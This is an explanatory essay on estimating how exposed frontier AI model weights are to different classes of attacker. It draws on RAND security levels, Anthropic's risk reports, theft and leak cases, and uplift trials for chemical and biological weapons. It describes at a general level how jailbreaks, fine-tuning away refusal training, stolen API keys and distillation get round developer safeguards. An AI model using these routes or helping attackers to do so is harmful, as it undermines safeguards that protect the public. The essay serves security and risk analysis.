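# Judging a frontier AI model's exposure separately for each class of attacker

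## Model weights and the attackers who might take them

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their frontier models on servers they control and sell access to them, so customers send questions and receive answers without ever holding the model itself. How well this protects the model from theft depends on the thief, who could be anyone from a hobbyist with a few free days to an intelligence service that can put a thousand people on the job for years.

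A developer's security might stop a criminal hacking group but not the world's best intelligence service. The developer hasn't released its model in the ordinary sense, because nobody can download it, and a fraudster who wants to use it has to open an account and use it under the developer's rules. But for an intelligence service willing to steal the files, the model is not much harder to get than one that anyone can download. A risk assessment that gives the model a single rating will be wrong about the intelligence service if the rating is "secure" and about the fraudster if it is "exposed".

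A frontier AI model's exposure can be judged separately for each class of attacker, rather than with a single verdict of "secure" or "exposed". A class is a group of possible attackers with similar means, such as top state services, organised criminals, or lone actors and small groups. Actor-specific exposure is how likely a given class is to have the model, or to be able to get it, without the limits the developer places on customers.

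### What a thief gets that a customer lacks

A model's weights are the very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs are good. When training ends, they hold most of what the developer paid for. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, puts the cost of developing closed models at hundreds of millions of dollars. The weights are stored in files that RAND expected to run to terabytes, and a thief who copies those files gets the model without paying to develop it.

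The thief also escapes the safeguards that depend on the developer's servers. Besides training its model to refuse some requests, a developer filters inputs and outputs, monitors for suspicious use, and closes accounts. Those last three safeguards don't apply to a copy running elsewhere. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, makes the same point about weights that developers publish on purpose. People who run a model on their own machines don't have to share data with the developer, which suits a hospital or a bank but also limits anyone's ability to monitor misuse.

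Refusal training is stored in a model's weights, so a stolen copy still has it. But whoever holds the weights can change them by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on examples of their choice. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) warned that a thief can remove safety training this way, and she rated that loss as much more serious than the loss of intellectual property. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that thieves, unlike companies, have no reputation, legal department or customers to give them reason for care.

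According to RAND, a thief who wants to use stolen weights also needs the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. The architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and a thief might infer it from the weights anyway. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, would cost less than $5. But the thief must first find machines large enough to hold terabytes of weights, and a small group would probably have to rent them. NTIA observes that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects whether legal tools such as takedown requests can reach them.

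RAND's list omits skilled staff, which probably makes the thief's task look easier than it is. Splitting a model of this size across many chips takes engineering work, as does retraining it without damaging it. A state service can assign people to this work, but a lone actor may not be able to. Even so, a thief needs less to use stolen weights than to use most stolen technology. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel about the theft of training methods, calls stolen weights "immediate, deployable capability". It contrasts them with a stolen method, which is worth little to an actor without the computing power, data and engineers to train a model with it, though he might sell it to someone who has them.

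### RAND's grades of attack and protection

RAND's 2024 report sorts attacks into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the resources behind them. The report drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted its definitions of the grades word for word two years later. The figures below are rough upper limits, so each grade covers operations that are about as capable as its description or less capable.

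| Grade | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure and access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No existing infrastructure; no access to the organisation |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure already in place; no access to the organisation |
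| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced information security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major cyberattack infrastructure already in place; no access to the organisation. Insiders also count here, with far fewer resources but significant access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in various fields, including cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications |
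| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people in the same range of fields, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades, plus the same state resources |

A grade describes an operation, and one organisation can run operations of several grades. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful that the most capable states give top priority. A capable hacker group counts as OC2 when it attacks without a particular target. A model's exposure to a top state therefore depends partly on how high a priority the model is for that state.

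By definition, each grade on the scale includes everything the grades below it can do. A developer exposed to one class of attacker is therefore exposed to every class above it. If it cannot stop ten professional criminals, for example, it cannot stop an intelligence service either. Insiders fit this scheme badly. A disgruntled researcher acting alone may have the budget of an OC1 attacker, but RAND places him in OC3 because of the access he already has.

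RAND graded attackers on their ability to steal a model, not on what they would do with it afterwards. OC3, for example, groups criminal hackers, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and angry employees together because defending against them takes a similar level of investment. Motive affects the grades only through the attacker's willingness to carry out the theft. When RAND's experts scored the feasibility of each attack method, they were asked to consider whether the attacker would accept its cost and risk.

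To each grade of attack RAND matched a security level:

- SL1 can likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1).
- SL2 can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2).
- SL3 can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3).
- SL4 can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4).
- SL5 is a level at which one could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by the strongest institutions (OC5).

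RAND itself chose the weaker wording for SL5, and it qualifies even the lower levels with "likely". Each level adds measures to those of the level below. At SL2 the weights are stored only on servers, never on staff laptops. At SL3 authorised staff work with them through software that makes copying hard, and the organisation has two independent layers of security. At SL4 there are four layers, and hardware caps how fast data can leave. The cap slows theft because the files are so large. At one megabyte a second, a single terabyte takes more than eleven days to copy out. At SL5 there are eight layers and, except when the model is in production use, the network has no connection to the outside world.

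RAND's method for building these levels provides evidence that criminals and states differ in what they could take. RAND listed 38 methods of attack, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in, and experts scored how feasible each was for each grade of attacker, from 1 (likely infeasible) to 5. Eight methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5. A developer could therefore block every method feasible for criminals and still be exposed to states through those eight.

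The scores are less certain than they look. They assume that the victim is an average technology company with SL1 protection, and each describes a single operation. RAND warns that repeated attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds. If each attempt had a 5% chance (an invented figure) and the attempts were independent, twenty of them would have about a 64% chance of producing at least one success. Experts also agreed far less about the strongest attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The line between criminals and states therefore rests on stronger expert agreement about criminals than about states.

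### How well developers protect their weights now

Developers' security levels are not public, so outsiders have to estimate them. In May 2025, Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group preparing for SL5, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, that perhaps a few of the most advanced had begun on SL4, and that some were much lower. Her estimate is now well over a year old.

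Newer sources are less specific but suggest the same pattern. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers might already follow the practices of the lower levels, but their levels are for protecting methods and build on the levels for weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to securing weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which is the SL3 standard, while others have made no public security commitment. The report also says that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers. Anthropic names attackers that it does not claim to stop.

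SL5 remains a plan. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving it was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since proposed a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities, and Thiergart's group aims to give American developers the option of SL5 by 2028.

If Thiergart's estimate is still roughly right, a typical frontier developer can keep out amateurs and probably most opportunistic professionals. It is uncertain whether the developer could stop organised criminals or its own employees, and a leading state service that decided to steal the model would have a good chance of succeeding. The developer in the opening example has reached SL3, so it is, if anything, slightly better protected than the typical one.

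### Thefts on the public record

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025, though intruders had breached leading AI companies in other ways, such as by getting into Microsoft's email systems. In 2024, RAND described one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model and a Mistral model. The two statements are compatible if a leak by someone who already had the files does not count as theft. The distinction hardly matters for exposure, because attackers of every class can have a copy after such a leak.

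At the beginning of October 2026, Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story in French translation, reported that few cases of stolen weights were known, which is less definite than the earlier "none". The story covered letters in which Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt to get at their weights. Khanna evidently found the public record insufficient. He also treated the classes of attacker separately. In his view, theft by a hostile non-state actor could endanger all of humanity, and theft by China could wipe out the American lead.

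The closest thing to a counterexample came later that month. Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for business customers, suffered two breaches. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators traced the first to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. Reports differ on what the intruders reached. Greig mentions datasets and other AI-related data. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes a company notice that mentions "incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, and the Russian business site Инк lists model weights. Criminals may well have obtained some weights. But Fireworks hosts open models, and nothing in these reports suggests that a frontier developer's closed weights were taken, so the statement of December 2025 still seems to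 hold for those weights.

Much of the news about "stolen" American models concerns distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of another company's model. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US security agencies accuse six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. RAND counts distillation among its 38 methods of attack, but it has to be distinguished from the theft of weights because the distiller ends up with a different model, which has some of the original's abilities and which the distiller had to pay to train. The distiller also remains a customer while collecting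 the answers, so the developer can filter, watch and ban it.

The absence of a confirmed theft is some reason to think that criminals do not hold a frontier developer's closed weights, but a much weaker reason to think that no state does. Criminals who steal for money usually have to sell the goods or demand a ransom, and either step tends to expose the theft. An intelligence service has good reason to keep a theft secret. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay in a system for years before anyone finds them, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

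## When a model counts as exposed to one class of attacker

Outsiders can only estimate the chance that a state has a particular model's weights, and an estimate must specify the model, the class of attacker and the date. "Claude Opus 4.6 is secure" is too vague to be true or false because it specifies neither an attacker nor a date. People can argue about a more specific claim, such as "There is a 5% chance that some organised criminal group had the weights of Claude Opus 4.6 on 1 March 2026" (the 5% is an invented figure).

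The date matters because nobody can undo a theft. If a developer tightens its security in March, a thief who copied the files in February still has them.

A class counts as having the model as soon as one member has it, but how much that matters also depends on the size of the class. There are only a handful of top state services, so one theft gives the model to a sizable share of the class. But if one hobbyist keeps a secret copy, all the other hobbyists still don't have it. For a large class, an estimate should therefore include roughly how many members have the model.

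A model is fully exposed to a class of attacker if attackers in that class have, or can get, a copy of the weights that they can run and alter. It is partially exposed if they get some of its abilities in another way, such as through a stolen account.

### Four claims about a thief

Discussions of stolen models tend to run together four claims:

- The class could take the model if it tried.
- The class has probably tried.
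- The class has the model.
- People planning against misuse should assume that the class has the model.

If theft is the only way for a class to get a model, the chance that it has the model is the chance that it has tried multiplied by the chance that a try succeeds. Suppose that a state would succeed with a probability of 80% and that there is a 50% chance it has tried. The chance that it has the model is then 40%. If the chance that it has tried is only 5%, the answer drops to 4%, although the state is just as capable as before. (All these figures are invented.)

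Each claim needs different evidence. Security tests and RAND's feasibility scores help to show whether a class of attacker could steal the model. The class's interests and any traces of intrusion help to show whether it has tried, which is why Khanna asked the companies about known attempts. Direct evidence that the class has the model would be something like a copy on its servers, which outsiders will seldom see.

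Whether to plan as if a state has the model depends on the losses from being wrong as well as on probability. Let p be the probability that the state has the model, L the loss from wrongly assuming that it doesn't, and C the loss from wrongly assuming that it does. It makes sense to plan as if the state has the model when p is greater than C / (C + L). If L is nine times C, the threshold is 10%, so a government could sensibly prepare for a state having stolen the model even if it thinks the state probably hasn't.

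Wrongly assuming that an attacker has a model can also do more harm than wrongly assuming that it doesn't. Suppose a developer argues that it may as well publish its weights because foreign states already have them. If they don't, publishing gives the model to them and everyone else. If C is nine times L, the developer should be at least 90% sure that the states have the weights before acting on this argument. Assuming that a state has the model is therefore cautious when building defences but reckless when deciding whether to publish.

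### What Anthropic claims about theft

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assesses the catastrophic risks from all the company's models. Anthropic keeps its more capable models under a stronger set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). It believes these protections make the weights difficult for most attackers to steal, apart from sophisticated insiders and attackers with nation-state backing, and it gives more specifics in the report's appendices.

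| Attackers | Does Anthropic claim strong protection? |
| --- | --- |
| Cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies | Yes, against most of them |
| Insiders without access to systems that process weights | Yes |
| State programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new chains of attack or by compromising an insider | No |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, able to build new attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about | No |
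| Insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or can request temporary access | No |

State hackers who attack widely without singling out Anthropic are hard to classify, because the main text excludes all state-backed attackers but the appendix excludes only state programmes that target the company. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy explicitly promised protection against broad, untargeted state campaigns.

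All of this concerns who could take the weights. Anthropic doesn't say that any excluded group has tried. Leaving a group out of a security promise doesn't prove that the group would succeed, but Anthropic also concedes that defending against sophisticated insiders and the strongest state attackers would take more investment in security than it has made. It is reasonable to conclude that those attackers would have a good chance if they seriously tried.

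Anthropic's promise is weaker than RAND's SL3 because it leaves out the insiders with the most useful access.

Anthropic widened that exclusion in May 2025, in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision to a footnote. The policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. The promise therefore no longer covered an engineer who had access to the weights and a grievance but no link to any government. That month, Anthropic also announced its first release under ASL-3, Claude Opus 4, in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

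### The dispute over cloud staff

How much the exclusion matters depends on who counts as an insider. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their own data centres, so people outside Anthropic look after machines that hold Claude's weights. In November 2025, Habryka argued on the forum LessWrong that this probably put Anthropic in breach of its own policy. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and he took that to include any such team at the three cloud companies. With an executive's backing, a team could get practically unlimited physical access to the machines, and he thought a competent one could then extract the weights without much difficulty.

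Habryka put the chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at only around 6%. But he objected that Anthropic had promised to stop a class of attacker that it probably couldn't, even if that class was unlikely to try.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections covered cloud environments like any other and that the company had made no exceptions. According to Habryka, Clinton later told him that the May 2025 change addressed the concern. Another Anthropic employee, whom Habryka calls Holden, also said that the attack was out of scope. When Habryka pressed him on the wording, Holden said he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights. He didn't know why the policy referred to access to systems that process the weights. On his reading, Anthropic still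 promises to stop a technician who can reach the machines but has no permission to touch the weights. Holden's impression was that Anthropic was well protected against such people, but Habryka thought this unlikely.

They also disagreed about how many people the broad definition covered. Habryka counted 2,000 to 3,000, though he and others he had asked had expected 50 to 100. Holden doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access.

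Much of this depends on whether physical access is enough to defeat a data centre's protections. One commenter pointed to Amazon's Nitro system, which is supposed to keep even the most privileged Amazon staff out of customers' data and has been reviewed by the security firm NCC Group. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of getting past such protections. He added that Anthropic itself had published a paper on what data centres would need to resist these attackers, which suggested to him that today's centres fall short.

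Habryka has the better case on the wording. Few readers would guess that "insider" includes an executive at another company, and Holden's explanation didn't match the text. The public evidence doesn't settle the technical question of whether cloud staff could extract the weights.

Another commenter noticed that if Anthropic can't stop its own engineers, it may also struggle to stop a criminal gang that has hijacked an engineer's account, which is how hackers often get into a company. Anthropic's controls partly address this. A second employee has to approve access to the weights, and Anthropic's systems reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, so a stolen password shouldn't work from the gang's own computers.

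### Later statements on who is out of scope

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August 2026, kept much the same boundary. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-focused blog commentary, the company still excludes sophisticated insiders and nation-state attackers with new attack chains. Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets the higher bar of protecting against these attackers. It also expects protection to get harder, partly because it keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as developers close off other ways to get at a model's abilities.

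Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the attackers a developer should stop depend on what its model can do. For a model that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. For a model that could replace scarce experts in developing novel weapons, or automate AI research, it recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them unilaterally. For models that automate AI research, it would also let developers under a credible shared safety regime stop treating one another as threats to their model weights.

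The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily adopt to comply with the EU's AI Act, requires signatories to specify the attackers their security is meant to stop. They must consider insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, drew on the Code to write a sample safety and security policy for a hypothetical developer.

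### How a state's stolen copy differs from an open release

A state that steals a model becomes one more holder of its weights. Other attackers, such as fraudsters, are no better off unless the state passes the model on. Publishing the weights, by contrast, gives every class of attacker access at once.

Secrecy also limits what the state can do with its copy, because every extra official or contractor who uses the model might reveal the theft. By contrast, people who download an open model can swap advice in public and share versions with the refusals removed.

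A top state has the computing power to run many copies of a model at once. Most people who download an open model don't, but they can pay a hosting company to run it for them. No reputable host would knowingly run stolen weights, so a leaked file of several terabytes might not help people with few resources the way an open release does.

A thief gets the model as it was on the day of the theft. A state has to steal again or stay inside the network to keep up with the developer. RAND observed that advanced intruders often go unnoticed for years, so one successful break-in could yield several generations of models. People who rely on open releases get a newer model only when a developer publishes one.

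Outside researchers can examine a published model for dangerous abilities and warn the people who would have to defend against them. After a secret theft, only the thief learns what a retrained copy can do. One commenter on Habryka's post saw an advantage even in this, calling bad cybersecurity "the poor man's auditing agreement" because a rival state could use stolen weights to check whether a model threatened its security. The commenter agreed that this was a terrible way to get an audit.

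If one state steals a model, the risk of harm by criminals and lone actors is far lower than if the model were openly released. The risk of harm that only a state could carry out may be about the same in both cases, or even higher after a theft, because defenders have no warning and may not have a comparable model to prepare with.

### Partial exposure

An attacker can get much of what a model offers without obtaining its weights. The ways of doing this differ in how much of the model's ability they provide, which classes of attacker can use them, and whether the developer can revoke that access.

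A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets a hosted model to answer questions it should refuse. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic worries most about jailbreaks that work on nearly any question in the field and don't make the model's answers worse. It thinks an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works only briefly wouldn't help much. To find such jailbreaks first, it pays up to $45,000 for each new one, and more than 100 hackers a month take part. In 2025 it predicted that an effective, publicly known jailbreak would be available on at most 10–20% of days. By February 2026 it knew of none in at least the previous six months. This is good evidence about jailbreaks that anyone could find online, but much weaker evidence about secret ones. Anthropic also admitted that it took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks it found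 privately.

Jailbreaks matter most for lone actors and small groups, who may have no other way to get a model's help with an attack. A state that wanted to hide a weapons programme would have good reason not to send its questions to an American company's servers. For less sensitive work, attackers do use hosted models. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) describes hacking operations in which people misused its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026. It found no malicious activity of this kind on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, although it could only count what it detected.

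An attacker with a stolen account can do whatever the real customer could. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident in April 2026 in which contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the code that lets a program use a model. The key gave access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which was accessible for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody had reached the weights. A developer can end this kind of access by cancelling the key, which isn't possible once someone has stolen a copy of the model.

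The same contractors had already had access that ordinary customers don't get. From May 2025 to April 2026, traffic from the firms that supply human feedback ran without the filters that block biological questions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people took part in these exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped Anthropic from recording what they would have flagged. When Anthropic later searched the stored conversations, it found no evidence of worrying misuse. For eleven months, then, its models were partly exposed, without its knowledge, to a large group of people whom only the contracting firms had vetted.

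A developer can stop the collection of answers for distillation, but it can't take back a model already trained on them. Distillation also takes computing power and skilled staff, so most criminals and lone actors can't do it. Anthropic accuses firms including Moonshot and DeepSeek of distillation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

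Anthropic counts distillation as successful if someone collects about 10,000 or more transcripts and gets a real improvement in coding, hacking or biology. It defends its Fable 5 model by hiding the detailed reasoning and rewriting some of the text the model produces between steps. It tested these defences by training other models on the resulting output. Those models gained clearly less in coding and hacking than they would have without the defences, but the results for biology were mixed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

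Leaked training methods improve an attacker's chance of building a model but don't give it one. They are also harder to protect than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a method is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that some methods can be explained in a short conversation. They count 44 ways to steal methods, compared with RAND's 38 for weights, and, like RAND, match the protection to the grade of attacker. A state with its own AI industry could benefit from leaked methods even if it never obtained the weights.

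Some people can lawfully use a model without the filters. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions and that other exemptions covered a few hundred people. Anthropic also offers Claude Gov, a version for US national security work that refuses fewer requests. Its users need a Secret or Top Secret clearance and must work on accredited government networks. Anthropic doesn't require filters on Claude Gov and said it didn't monitor how people used it. It was willing to serve any number of authorised users, and millions of people hold such clearances.

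The US government is one of the top cyber powers. If "top state services" includes American agencies, part of the class can already use Claude without filters, without having stolen it. This access doesn't give the agencies weights they can alter, and in February the strongest model behind Claude Gov was Sonnet 4.5, which was less capable than Opus 4.6. A foreign spy with an American clearance could get the same access. Anyone estimating exposure to state services should therefore specify which states they include.

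### Hard cases

When a state recruits an engineer at the developer to steal the model, the theft counts towards the model's exposure to states, because exposure depends on who ends up with the model. Counting it again as a separate insider risk would overstate the total, unless the engineer also keeps a copy. Anthropic likewise lists compromising insiders among the methods of state programmes that target it.

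Engineers who act alone out of a grudge belong in a separate class from other lone actors, because their access makes their chance of success a poor guide to that of the others. The risk from this class depends on how many people have such access. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of attempting a theft in a given year, and their decisions were independent, there would be about a 1% chance of at least one attempt among 100 people. Among 3,000 people, the upper end of Habryka's count, it would be about 26%. The rate is invented, but the comparison shows why the argument over the word "insider" mattered. Two-person approval would stop some of these attempts, because the engineer would have to deceive or recruit a colleague.

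A state capable of taking the model might have other priorities. It probably hasn't tried, so the chance that it has a copy is low. An assessor should therefore give separate figures for the chance that the state has the model now and the chance that it would get it if it made a serious attempt. The state's priorities could change overnight, but an operation to take the model can last a year or more. By then the developer may have replaced the model, so the models most at risk from such a state may be ones that the developer hasn't trained yet.

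Finally, a developer may keep a model entirely to itself. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff were making heavy use of an unreleased model called Model 2. The company described it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", according to the commentator thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Customers can't jailbreak or distil a model they can't reach, and attackers can't steal access to it through customer accounts, because none exist. For criminals and lone actors, that removes most of the routes to partial exposure.

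Keeping Model 2 in-house does much less to change its exposure to a state that wants the weights. The weights are still stored on servers, which can't be cut off from the company's staff because they use the model heavily. Internal tools may also have fewer restrictions than products, and Anthropic recommends that developers of models able to automate AI research take this into account when they guard against their own employees. Keeping the model in-house may mean fewer copies in fewer data centres, which would help. But an unreleased model that is better than anything on sale is also a more attractive target, and Model 2's existence has been public knowledge since August.

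## How much a stolen model adds to what each class can already do

Uplift is how much a model raises an attacker's chance of success, or the harm the attack does, above that attacker's baseline. The baseline is what the attacker could do without the model, using its own experts, its own models and any public model. A lone amateur and a state weapons programme have very different baselines, so the same model gives them different amounts of uplift.

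Suppose an attack needs a sound plan and competent execution, and a model helps only with the plan. The table uses invented figures to show how much the model might help a lone novice and a state programme full of experts.

| | Lone novice | Expert programme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a sound plan without the model | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of a sound plan with the model | 50% | 75% |
| Chance of carrying out a sound plan | 1% | 80% |
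| Overall chance of success without the model | 0.05% | 48% |
| Overall chance of success with the model | 0.5% | 60% |
| Relative gain | 10 times | 1.25 times |
| Absolute gain | 0.45 percentage points | 12 percentage points |

The model raises the novice's chance of success tenfold and the programme's by a quarter, but the programme gains about 27 times as many percentage points. If a success by the programme would do ten times as much harm as a novice's, the model adds as much expected harm to one attempt by the programme as to about 270 attempts by novices. Whether that many novices would try depends on their motives.

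Measured as a ratio, a stolen model raises novices' chance of success more than experts', partly because no chance can exceed 100%. A programme that already succeeds 48% of the time can only slightly more than double its chance, however good the model is. Experts who already succeed almost every time may still use a model to work faster, hit more targets or do more damage, none of which a success rate measures.

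A stolen model also adds less if the attacker could have used another model instead. If the programme's chance of success is 48% without a model, 57% with a free one and 60% with the stolen one, the theft adds 3 points, not 12. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers both the absolute risk from Anthropic's models and the marginal risk, given that other developers' models exist.

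### Tests with novices

The lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, concerns novices. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage but need not be new. Anthropic finds it hard to be fully confident whether a model passes this threshold, so it treats its recent frontier models as if they do.

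Some of the evidence comes from a trial described in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Anthropic hired people without special expertise through two contracting firms and gave them up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had eight to ten people. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other participants could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the main steps. Of the seven developers the institute compared, only Anthropic had run a trial of this kind.

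The control group scored 25% on average and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, which Anthropic reported as a 2.53-fold uplift. This was a large effect, since the uplift couldn't have exceeded 4-fold with a control score of 25%, but the groups were small. The scores measure the quality of a written plan, not the share of participants who could have obtained a weapon.

A March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley found a larger gain. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that novices with several frontier models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with ordinary internet search. The models included OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, both from 2025.

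In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt laboratory work with or without AI models from 2025. On the main outcome, 5.2% of those with AI succeeded, against 6.6% of those without, which is four people against five if the groups were about equal in size. The trial found no sign that AI helped novices complete the work, but so few succeeded that a moderate gain or loss can't be ruled out.

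These results are compatible, because a model can greatly improve a novice's plan without giving him the skill to carry it out. In the invented example, the model makes the novice ten times as likely to succeed, but a laboratory trial with 77 such novices in each group would still probably record no successes. The planning trials are good evidence that models help novices with the knowledge they lack, but the laboratory trial is a better guide to whether that help makes novices dangerous.

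Newer models score higher on tests of knowledge. Mythos 5 scored 56% on a test of practical virology that includes images, while experts averaged 22%. But a higher score on written questions doesn't show that novices have overcome the difficulty they had in the laboratory.

### Tests with experts

Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, concerns well-resourced teams developing novel chemical or biological weapons. Only a small number of world-leading specialists can guide this work, so a team would normally have to recruit one. A model reaches CB-2 if a team could use it in place of that specialist.

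In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, though it found this much less clear than for earlier models. It also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both can be true because CB-2 measures whether the model can replace a specialist. A state programme that already has specialists could work faster and make fewer mistakes with a model that falls well short of replacing them. Staying below CB-2 is therefore only weak evidence that a model would be of little use to the strongest attackers.

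Anthropic ran one of its exercises with experts on a harmless substitute for weapons work. Six pairs, each made up of a biologist with a PhD and an expert in using language models, had Mythos 5 and 16 hours to devise a way of protecting rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility.

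Anthropic took this as its strongest sign of CB-2 ability, because the model seemed to have cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But if the six pairs had been ranked at random, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five. The graders also estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. If they were right, the model saved both specialists and generalists a great deal of time, but no pair worked without the model, so this is an expert guess.

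Anthropic repeated the exercise for a later model with two specialist pairs and three generalist pairs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the specialists did slightly better this time, although the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart. The specialists noticed technical details that the model had missed, such as a conflict between resistance genes. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

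Exercises closer to weapons work gave weaker results. For Mythos 5, five teams developed catastrophic scenarios. Each team had a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. An earlier trial with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's model from April, had a similar outcome. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessments, no participant produced a plan that graders considered both highly uplifted and credible to carry out.

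Anthropic also asks experts to rate uplift on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could offer). The biologists who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median rating of 2, meaning that it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. No expert in this exercise has yet given a model a 4. Based on these and other results, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2.

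In the chemistry tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave more help to users with more expertise. The model made arithmetic errors, stated guesses as confidently as facts, and continued with plans after detecting flaws in them. An expert can catch these mistakes and use the rest of the answer, while a novice may follow them. Experts may therefore have less to learn from a model but be better able to use what it gives them.

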